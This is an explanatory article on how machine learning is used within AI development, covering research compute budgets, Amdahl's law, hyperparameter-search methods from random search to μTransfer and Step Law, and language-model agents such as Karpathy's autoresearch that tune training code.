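# Machine learning in the development of AI: hyperparameter search, chip design and data-centre cooling

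## What AI development consumes and where machine learning can save it

Machine learning is the family of methods by which a program improves at a task by working through data or repeated trials, without a programmer writing out the rules. Its best-known products are language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies that develop artificial intelligence also use machine learning to choose the settings of training runs, speed up low-level code, lay out and refine AI chips, and run data-centre cooling. Engineers built the early systems for these purposes to do one job each, but since 2025 general language models have taken over part of the work.

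An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the program processes a large amount of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Developers have to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, and the number of layers in the model. No formula gives the best values, so developers find them mostly by trial and error.

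### Researchers, experiments, chips and electricity

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of models that the company released. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. They estimate that the share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

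The figures for the two Chinese companies are rough. Both disclosed their total spending when they listed in Hong Kong, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from an estimated number of arithmetic operations, an assumed rate of useful work per chip and an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to about 12%. Chips also tend to stand idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Still, all three companies used most of their research computing for work other than the final runs.

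The research group Epoch AI split the total expenses of three developers into computing for research, computing for customers, and staff. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's late-2025 projections, which did not separate staff from other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
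| Computing for customers | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900m (30%), including other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | counted under staff | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |

Research computing costs more than staff in every column, though the gap was narrower a few years ago. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI estimated that chips, servers and the cables between them made up 47–67% of development cost, research staff 29–49% and electricity only 2–6% (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024). The same paper found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

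Developers can therefore economise on four inputs: researchers' time, experiments, chips and electricity. These overlap, since each experiment uses some of the other three. Hyperparameter search with statistical models saves experiments by finding good settings in fewer trials. Language models that tune training code save researchers' time, and also chip time if the resulting code runs faster. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that rewrites programs, lets Google do more computation on chips it already owns. AlphaChip, also from Google, saves the weeks that engineers spend arranging the parts of a new chip, and language models that rewrite circuit designs are meant to produce circuits that need less area or power. Using machine learning to control data-centre cooling saves electricity.

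### The search loop

Most of these systems run the same cycle. A person with a new coffee grinder who wants a good espresso goes through it too:

1. Propose a candidate. The coffee drinker picks a grind setting.
2. Score it. They make a cup and taste it.
3. Record the score beside the earlier ones.
4. Use the record to choose the next candidate: a finer grind if the last cup was sour, a coarser one if it was bitter.

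The cycle then repeats until the coffee is good enough or the beans run out. The methods differ most in the fourth step. The crudest method picks the next setting at random, without using the record. Others fit a statistical model to the record to calculate which untried setting looks most promising, or give the record to a language model and ask it to suggest a better setting.

The *evaluator* is whatever produces the score in the second step. In the espresso example, it is the taster; in engineering, it is a program, a simulation or a physical measurement. Its speed limits how many candidates a search can test. An evaluator that takes one minute per candidate can score 1,440 a day, while one that takes a week can score only 52 a year. A full training run of a large model takes weeks or months, and a chip takes even longer to design and manufacture, so engineers cannot build the finished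 model or chip every time they want to test a candidate.

The way round this is to use a *proxy objective*, an easily measured score that stands in for the quantity that matters, which is hard to measure. The coffee drinker can use a stopwatch instead of tasting, since a shot that takes 25 to 30 seconds usually tastes decent. AI developers train a small model for a short time and hope that the best settings carry over to the large one. Chip designers estimate the total length of wire in a layout long before they know how fast the finished chip will run. But a search finds whatever scores well, including bad candidates. An espresso made from stale beans can take 28 seconds and still taste bad, and the more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find one like this.

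The *baseline* is the existing method or human design with which people compare the result. A claimed gain means little without it, because almost anything improves on a bad starting point. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, since the number depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. A better baseline is a skilled person working on the same code, who would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

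### Reinforcement learning and language-model agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. At each step the system observes a situation and picks an action using a rule called the policy, which is now usually a neural network. In a common version, the policy starts out acting more or less at random. After each round of attempts, the training algorithm changes the network's weights so that actions that led to better-than-expected rewards become more likely. The reward may come only at the end of a long series of actions, as in a board game, where the only score is the final result. RL suits problems in which one decision limits the next, such as placing the parts of a chip one after another or adjusting a cooling plant every few minutes. It produces a policy that engineers can reuse on new cases, whereas an ordinary search produces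 a single good candidate. Training usually takes a very large number of attempts, and the reward is often a proxy objective, with the weakness described above.

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as editing a file or starting a test, and feeds back the results so that the model can write its next command. An agent can rewrite the program being optimised, so the candidates in a search no longer have to come from a list of settings that an engineer drew up beforehand. Anthropic reports that its staff copied short snippets out of chatbots from 2023, that agents wrote and edited whole files from 2025, and that by mid-2026 agents ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents. The company finds Claude at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still well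 behind them at choosing what to aim for. In most of the search loops described here, people make that choice when they decide what the evaluator measures.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one of these systems makes some part of AI development much faster. The gain for the whole depends on how large that part was. Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let p be the fraction of that time that goes to the part in question. If that part becomes s times faster, it takes p/s instead of p, while the remaining 1 − p stays as it was. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

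1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Doubling the speed of a part that makes up 5% of the work reduces the total time to 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975 of the original. The whole becomes 1/0.975 = 1.026 times as fast, a gain of about 2.6%. If the part took no time, the total would fall to 0.95 and the gain would be about 5.3%, the most that any improvement to that part could achieve. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007) gives the general form of this limit as 1/(1 − p), where p is the part's share of the original time.

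The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who was arguing against machines built from many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of executed instructions were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence, and that a special-purpose system might at best halve this. The remaining housekeeping would limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing, however many processors shared the other work. The paper contains no equation, but the modern formula gives nearly the same answer. If 20% of the work must run in sequence, the limit is 1/0.2, or 5 times.

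The same arithmetic applies to money. If final training runs take 9.6% of a research computing budget, a method that halves the cost of only those runs saves 4.8% of the budget. Speeding up code that both experiments and final runs use can save far more. Electricity made up 2–6% of development cost in the 2024 study, so free power would have saved no more than that.

The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but laboratories tend to use the savings to run more experiments. It also assumes that money can buy every input. Where a data centre cannot get a larger grid connection, a megawatt saved on cooling can power additional chips, which makes it worth much more than the reduction in the electricity bill.

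Anthropic reports encountering Amdahl's law in its own organisation, where human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more and more code. For example, a hypothetical engineer who spends 40% of the week writing code, and now does that part eight times faster, would finish the week's work only about 1.5 times as fast. If the extra code also needs extra review, the gain is smaller.

### One-off and compounding gains

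Some improvements keep saving the same amount but don't lead to further improvements. A better cooling controller is almost entirely of this kind. It lowers the electricity bill every month, but the lower bill does little to help anyone build the next controller, and the energy used for cooling cannot fall below zero. Ten unrelated savings of 1% combine to about 9.6%, but engineers have to find each one without help from the others.

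A language model that speeds up the development of its successor may produce one that is better at finding the next speed-up. If every round made development 10% faster, ten rounds would make it 2.6 times as fast. But if the first round brought 10% and each later round only half as much as the one before, the total gain would level off at about 21%. Whether AI development is closer to the first case or the second depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out. It also depends on how much of the work nobody has sped up, since that work takes a growing share of the time in each round (Amdahl's law).

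In late 2026, specialised optimisers are still used for jobs such as hyperparameter search, chip layout and cooling, while general language models write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share above 80%. In the autumn, after Anthropic published the filing for its stock-market listing, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported 90%. Code is only one part of the work, so these figures are a poor measure of how much faster AI development as a whole goes.

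## Hyperparameter search with statistical models

A developer has to train a model with a given learning rate to find out how well that rate works. Every trial in a hyperparameter search is therefore a training run, and testing a hundred settings on a full-sized model takes about a hundred times as much computation as training it once. The score is usually the model's loss (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) on data kept out of training. During training, an algorithm can calculate which way to adjust each weight, but a hyperparameter search normally relies on the scores alone. Engineers call this kind of search *black-box optimisation*.

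### Grid search and random search

In a grid search, the developer lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. With five values each, two hyperparameters need 25 runs, four need 625 and seven need 78,125.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that drawing every setting at random usually works better than searching a grid over the same ranges, because only a few hyperparameters matter much for any one problem. If the learning rate matters and a second setting hardly does, a three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine. A developer who knew in advance which hyperparameters mattered could build a good grid, but the important ones change from one data set to the next.

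Bergstra and Bengio tested this on eight image-classification problems for which earlier researchers had tuned small neural networks with grids of about 100 trials on average. Random searches of eight trials did as well or better. Of the seven hyperparameters, between one and four had a noticeable effect, depending on the data set, and the learning rate was always among them. Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older type of network with 32 hyperparameters in this test. It matched a careful mixture of grids and manual tuning on four of seven data sets, did better on one and did worse on two.

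If good settings fill 5% of the search space, a random search of T trials finds at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95^T, which is about 95% for 60 trials. The formula doesn't include the number of hyperparameters, but with more of them the good region may be much smaller than 5%. Random search also doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, so the sixtieth trial has the same chance of success as the first.

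### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the score of untried settings. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) used a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For each untried setting x, the Gaussian process gives a predicted loss μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which describes how far off the prediction may be. The standard deviation is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them. In the espresso example, someone who has tasted grind settings 10 and 14 has a fair idea of how 12 will taste but little idea about 30.

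An *acquisition function* then turns the two numbers into a single value for how worthwhile the trial would be. Snoek and colleagues used expected improvement:

EI(x) = σ(x) · [γ(x) · Φ(γ(x)) + φ(γ(x))], with γ(x) = (f_best − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Here f_best is the lowest loss so far, so γ is the predicted gain in standard deviations. Φ(γ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below γ, and φ(γ) is the height of the bell curve at γ. The result is the average amount by which the trial would improve on f_best, counting no improvement as zero.

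Suppose the best loss so far is 3.00 and the choice is between two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted loss | γ | Φ(γ) | φ(γ) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.98 ± 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.977 | 0.054 | 0.01 × (2.0 × 0.977 + 0.054) ≈ 0.020 |
| B | 3.02 ± 0.10 | −0.2 | 0.421 | 0.391 | 0.10 × (−0.2 × 0.421 + 0.391) ≈ 0.031 |

Candidate A would almost certainly set a new record (a 98% chance), but only by about 0.02. Candidate B has a 42% chance of setting a record, but a 12% chance of beating the current one by 0.10 or more. The search therefore tries B. A rule that maximised the chance of any improvement would pick A and would tend to improve in small steps. After running B, the program adds its actual loss to the data, refits the surrogate and calculates again. Fitting takes far less time than training a network, so the extra computation saves time overall if it avoids even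 a few runs.

Snoek and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An expert had carefully tuned a network to an error rate of 18%. Bayesian optimisation of nine hyperparameters reduced this to 14.98%, with a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. But Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Hyperband* that they could not reproduce the result, even after the original researchers sent them the settings. The best network from their search reached 17.0%, so the advantage over the expert may be closer to one percentage point than three.

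A comparison with grid search is less open to this doubt. Other researchers had used a grid of 288 settings to tune a program that sorts documents by topic, and Snoek and colleagues repeated that search. Each run took five to ten hours, so the full grid took 60 to 120 processor-days. Bayesian optimisation found a better setting in a fraction of the runs.

The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, so fitting one to ten times as many trials takes about a thousand times as long. Gaussian processes also lose much of their advantage when there are many hyperparameters, because almost every candidate is then far from everything the search has tried.

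### Parzen estimators and evolution strategies

A Gaussian process predicts the score from the settings. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, instead models which settings are typical of good and of worse scores. It splits the finished trials into a good group, say the best fifth, and the rest. For each group, it estimates how common every value is by centring a small bump-shaped curve on each value tried and adding up the curves. It then picks a candidate that is common in the good group and rare in the other.

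For example, suppose 8 of the best 20 trials used a learning rate near 0.001, but only 8 of the other 80 did. The shares are 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4. If rates near 0.01 make up 10% of the best 20 trials and 30% of the rest, their ratio is a third, so TPE will try a rate near 0.001 next. Under the method's assumptions, the candidate with the highest ratio also has the highest expected improvement.

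The "tree" in tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) refers to hyperparameters that apply only when others take certain values. A network with two layers has no third-layer size, for example, so TPE estimates that hyperparameter only from trials that had a third layer. Bergstra and colleagues found random search unreliable for deep belief networks, whereas TPE and a related method based on Gaussian processes found significantly better settings than any published before.

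The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the search space and ranks them by score, without trying to predict the scores. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and changes its shape. If the best ones combined a high learning rate with a large batch size, the distribution stretches in that diagonal direction and the next batch contains more such combinations. The distribution widens while successive moves point the same way and narrows when they start to cancel out.

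CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so one very bad score does little harm. A laboratory can also run all the candidates in a batch at once. But the method usually needs many batches to learn the right shape for its search distribution, so it suits quick evaluations better than long training runs.

### Stopping bad runs early

All of these methods can waste time by fully training unpromising configurations (combinations of settings). *Successive halving* starts many short runs, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer and repeats. The fraction kept need not be a half. Li, Jamieson and colleagues give an example that starts with 81 configurations and keeps only the best third after each round.

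| Round | Configurations | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search takes 405 epochs, enough for only five full training runs. Training all 81 configurations for the full 81 epochs would take 6,561. If the surviving configurations continue from their saved weights instead of starting again, the search takes only 297 epochs.

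Stopping weak configurations early may discard a good one that starts slowly. A small learning rate often looks worse than a large one after one epoch but better after 81. The developer must therefore choose between training many candidates briefly and training a few for longer, usually without knowing which suits the problem.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues designed Hyperband to avoid this choice. It runs successive halving several times, varying how many configurations it starts with and how long it first trains each one. In the example, the first run starts with 81 configurations at 1 epoch each, and later runs start with 27 new ones at 3 epochs, 9 at 9 epochs, 6 at 27 epochs and 5 at the full 81 epochs. The last run is ordinary random search. When they tried Hyperband on a small network for reading handwritten digits, starting with 27 configurations worked best, and Hyperband did nearly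 as well as if they had known that beforehand.

They then compared Hyperband with three Bayesian methods, including TPE, on three image data sets. On two of them, Hyperband was more than ten times as fast as the standard Bayesian methods. On the third, a set of photographed house numbers, the Bayesian methods were competitive, and one did better than Hyperband when it could also stop runs early. The two approaches are easy to combine, since Hyperband can take its candidates from a surrogate model instead of drawing them at random.

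### Population-based training

The best learning rate early in training is often too high later on. Population-based training (PBT) searches for a schedule of values while the models train. A laboratory might start 20 copies of a model with different hyperparameters. Every thousand steps, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of the worst four copies with those of the best four, then randomly changes the copied hyperparameters by perhaps 20% up or down. At the end, the laboratory has a finished model and a schedule, which is the history of that model's hyperparameters.

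Population-based training (PBT) with 20 copies of a model uses as much computing as 20 training runs, but takes no longer than one if there are enough chips to train all the copies at once. Lowering the learning rate usually reduces the loss straight away, so PBT may favour copies whose learning rate was lowered too soon over copies that would have done better in the long run.

*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) describes a version of the method that Google ran as a service. A central controller sets which saved model each new piece of training starts from, so the copies don't all have to run at the same time. WaveNet, a neural network that produces speech, converged faster and reached better accuracy with the service than with existing tuning methods.

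### Google Vizier

Google runs hyperparameter search as a shared internal service called Vizier. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the company's de facto parameter tuning engine. An engineer enters the range of each hyperparameter, and the engineer's own machines then get candidate values from Vizier, train a model with them and report the score. Vizier uses a Gaussian process with expected improvement by default for searches of fewer than a thousand trials. Golovin and colleagues recommend a proprietary local search for tens of thousands of trials, where a Gaussian process would be too slow.

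Vizier can also stop runs early. One rule predicts a run's final score from its learning curve so far and stops the run if it seems unlikely to beat the best score already found. This saved about 50% of the processor-hours in tuning deep networks, with results about as good. A simpler rule stops a run whose best score so far is worse than the median of earlier runs at the same step. It made random search two to three times as fast and still found the best configuration in every test.

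Teams often tune nearly the same model repeatedly, so Vizier can reuse old searches. It fits a Gaussian process to the oldest search, then a second one to the first one's errors on the next search, and so on. Golovin and colleagues tested this on mathematical functions with ten inputs and a known best value, allowing only six trials per search. After 30 searches in a row, the gap between Vizier's result and the best value was 37% of the gap left by random search.

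The Hyperband researchers claimed that random search with twice as many trials is about as good as Bayesian optimisation. Among Vizier's test functions, this was true only for those with more than about 16 inputs.

In one extreme case, a Google research project on recurrent neural networks used Vizier for millions of trials, each training a separate model. In the slides *Open Source Vizier*, Song lists Search, Ads and YouTube among the products that use the service and reports thousands of users a month. Google staff also used it to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, with diners in the company's cafés judging the cookies. Language models now compete with such methods at choosing settings, but the 2017 paper had already shown that a laboratory could hand much of this work to a statistical model.

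### The tuning of AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang et al., 2018) describes how the team tuned it. They already had reliable ways to train the networks, so they concentrated on the settings that govern play, such as how widely to search and how to divide the thinking time. They scored each candidate version by its win rate in a series of games against a fixed version of AlphaGo.

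The team first tuned one setting at a time over a grid. Testing each value took 1,000 games, or 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days. With Bayesian optimisation, they needed only 50 games per candidate. A win rate from 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 games. They accounted for this error in the Gaussian process, which can average out noise across neighbouring candidates.

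In two rounds of development before the match, tuning the search settings raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. The abstract gives 66.5% for the last version before the match, but the body of the paper gives that figure for a different task, dividing up thinking time, where the baseline was a fixed 30 seconds per move. All of these games were between versions of AlphaGo, so they don't show how much the tuning helped against a human.

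The team passed each round's settings to the developers of the next version. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings, the first two gains are worth 94 and 103 points. If the gains add up fully, a version with both improvements would win about 76% of games against a version with neither.

Many of the settings interacted, so tuning them one at a time, or sometimes even in pairs, could not find the best combination. AlphaGo judged positions partly with a neural network and partly by quickly playing out the rest of the game many times. As the networks improved, the optimiser gave these playouts less and less weight, which influenced the team's eventual decision to drop them. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, works without them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the developers of AlphaGo Zero again used Bayesian optimisation, and AlphaZero, which also plays chess, reused its settings.

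### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

AlphaGo's developers could evaluate each candidate setting within hours because they kept the neural networks fixed. Nobody can evaluate settings for training a leading language model that quickly. Denain and Wu estimate that carrying out each of OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 eleven times would have cost more than the company's entire research computing budget, and eleven trials would be a very small hyperparameter search.

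Developers therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for the large one. This works badly when the network is set up in the usual way. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, widened a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrow network gave very poor results on the wide one.

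This happens because each unit sums the signals from all the units in the layer below. At the start the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the width. But a training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up in proportion to the width. In a network 16 times as wide, the same learning rate can change a layer's output about 16 times as much per step. Dividing the learning rate by 16 everywhere would prevent this, but the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, doesn't have this problem and would then hardly learn.

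Yang and colleagues instead use a set of rules called maximal update parametrization, or μP. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the learning rate of the hidden layers is inversely proportional to the width, while that of the embedding layer stays the same. Other rules adjust the size of the initial weights. The developer tunes a single master learning rate, which determines the rate for each layer, and the best master rate is nearly the same at every width. In the full procedure, which the researchers call μTransfer, the developer sets up both models according to μP, tunes the small one and copies its settings to the large one.

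The researchers tried the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (weights). They ran a random search on a copy with its width reduced from 4,096 to 256, which had about 40 million parameters. The search used 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The large model then did better overall than OpenAI's published model of the same size and about as well as one twice as large. Some of the gain may have other causes. The researchers had to use more precise arithmetic than OpenAI because the training kept failing, and when they retrained the original for comparison, they gave it a different attention mechanism by mistake.

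Their test on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, is cleaner. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, which took about as much compute as training BERT-large (350 million parameters) once. Using μP to copy the settings they found to BERT-large gave a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for well-tuned existing settings. When they copied the settings without μP, training failed.

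Newer studies confirm that μP works across widths. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found the same best learning rate for models from 0.24 to 8.02 billion parameters, using a newer training algorithm called Muon, though each run was short, at 1.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes the development of a video model, reports that learning rates carried over from 30 million to 1 billion parameters with minimal adjustment.

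Settings transfer less reliably across changes in depth and training time. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tested image classifiers and found that settings carried over well to wider models but not to a much deeper one, as expected from a theory that covers only width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need a lower learning rate even with μP. Yang and colleagues had warned that settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer, because the right amount also depends on the quantity of data.

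Most of μP may also be unnecessary. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that changing only how the usual set-up treats the embedding layer made settings transfer about as well as with μP. This fits the explanation above, in which the embedding layer's learning rate ends up too low when developers lower the rate for the whole network.

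### Formulas for learning rate and batch size

Another approach leaves the set-up of the network alone. Developers train many small models, find the best settings for each and fit a formula that predicts them for larger ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this on an unusual scale at the Chinese company StepFun. They trained 3,700 language models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, which took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost more than $1 million. The result, which they call Step Law, is a pair of formulas:

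learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^(0.307)

batch size = 0.58 · D^(0.571)

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding layer, and D is the number of training tokens. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes between weight updates. Doubling the size of the model lowers the best learning rate by 39%. Doubling the data raises the best learning rate by 24% and the best batch size by 49%. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens.

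Li, Zheng and colleagues kept this last case out of the fitting and used it as a test. They trained 120 models of this size with different learning rates and batch sizes. The loss at the predicted settings was 0.09% above the best of the 120. For four earlier formulas, including one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, the gap was 0.37% to 0.95%.

The error is small partly because the loss is nearly flat around the best settings, so a moderately wrong learning rate raises the loss only slightly. The comparison also favours Step Law, because the learning rate for all 120 models fell to the same tiny final value as in the runs used to derive Step Law, while most of the earlier formulas assumed a different schedule. When the researchers changed the mixture of training data, for instance to more than half program code, the error stayed within 0.25%.

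In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a formula for the learning rate on models with more than one billion parameters, though still far smaller than the leading models of 2026. They tried seven learning rates on models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters and extrapolated to models of 4 and 12 billion, each trained on 500 billion tokens. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. At both larger sizes, the model using the formula's learning rate scored higher on multiple-choice tests in English and Chinese than one tuned with an extended version of μTransfer.

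As the amount of data grows, the best learning rate rises as D^0.307 in Step Law but falls as D^(−0.351) in the formula from Zhou and colleagues. Batch size probably explains much of this difference. Zhou and colleagues kept it fixed at 4 million tokens, whereas in Step Law it grows as D^0.571. By a common rule, which the Summer-22B developers also used, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. This rule alone would make the learning rate grow as D^0.286, which is nearly all of the increase in Step Law. It can't explain why the rate falls in the other study, but the two studies also used different learning-rate schedules. Zhou and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, while the StepFun team lowered it gradually over the run.

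Later work tries to separate these influences. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a formula that treats the number of training steps and the batch size as separate variables, and correctly recovers how the best batch size grows. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) refits Step Law for models below 59 million parameters and notes that Step Law's predictions can be compared with measured results only when the training algorithm and learning-rate schedule are the same. A developer who changes either may have to repeat part of the sweep before relying on the formula for an expensive run.

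## Language-model agents that tune training code

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small open-source project in which a language-model agent rewrites a model's training code overnight. Other researchers then used it to compare agents with the older methods on the same task.

### How autoresearch works

The project has three main files. `prepare.py` prepares the training data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. `train.py` holds the language model, the training algorithm and all the settings in about 630 lines, and the agent may change anything in it. The user writes the agent's instructions in `program.md`, in plain English. Data Science Dojo describes the loop roughly as follows:

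1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole of `train.py`.
2. It decides on a change and edits the file.
3. It trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).
4. It reads the score and the peak memory use from a log.
5. If the score has improved, the edited file becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of unseen text. A byte is about one letter of English, and a lower score is better. Each run takes five minutes, which allows 12 runs an hour, or about 100 a night. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* gives the same nightly figure.

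Every run gets five minutes of training, however much text it processes. An edit can therefore improve the result by making the code faster or by making the model learn more from each sentence, but an edit that improves learning and halves the speed will probably make the result worse. The best script may also differ from one type of GPU to another. Performance after five minutes is a proxy objective, since some changes help early in training but do harm later.

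The keep-or-discard rule makes the search follow a single path. It rejects any edit that raises the loss, even one that would have lowered it when combined with a second edit. Karpathy told his followers that the next step was to have many agents explore different paths in parallel, according to Fortune (2026). He also wrote that the method would work for any measure that is efficient to evaluate or has an efficient proxy.

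In March 2026 Karpathy reported that an agent had worked for about two days on a small version of nanochat, his program for training chatbots, and tried about 700 changes. About 20 improved the score, some by correcting oversights such as a missing scale factor in the attention mechanism. These changes also helped a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight GPUs.

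Bansal (2026) notes in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that the same training had taken three hours a month earlier. Much of that larger saving came from a switch to different training data. Karpathy had tuned nanochat by hand before he started the agent, so the 11% came on top of an expert's work. But he did not run an ordinary hyperparameter search on the same script, so his results don't show whether the job needed a language model.

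### A comparison of nine methods

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine methods on the autoresearch task, which was to improve a language model of about 50 million parameters in five-minute runs. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one Nvidia H200 GPU, and the researchers repeated everything three times with different random seeds.

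Most of the methods could change only 14 hyperparameters. To limit their own influence on the list, the researchers had a program collect every constant with a capitalised name from Karpathy's script. The list included four learning rates, two batch sizes, the number of layers, the weight decay and six others. The researchers set each hyperparameter's permitted range by hand.

Four of the methods use no language model: random search; TPE, which favours values common among the best trials; CMA-ES, which moves and reshapes a cloud of candidates; and SMAC, which predicts scores with a large set of decision trees. Two versions of LLAMBO use a language model in place of the statistical surrogate. Two more methods are agents in Karpathy's style, one that can only suggest values for the 14 hyperparameters and one that can rewrite the whole script. The ninth method, Centaur, is the researchers' own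 combination of CMA-ES and a language model.

The language model was usually Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers also tried some of the methods with a much smaller Qwen model and with larger commercial models. All searches started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

| Method | Language model | Bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs that ran out of memory |
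|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Qwen 0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 13% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
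| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | Qwen 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | Qwen 27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent with 14 hyperparameters | Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

When tuning the same 14 hyperparameters, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES all did clearly better than the methods that used only a language model. The agent limited to these hyperparameters hardly improved on Karpathy's settings. It made tiny changes from one trial to the next and settled early in a small region of the search space.

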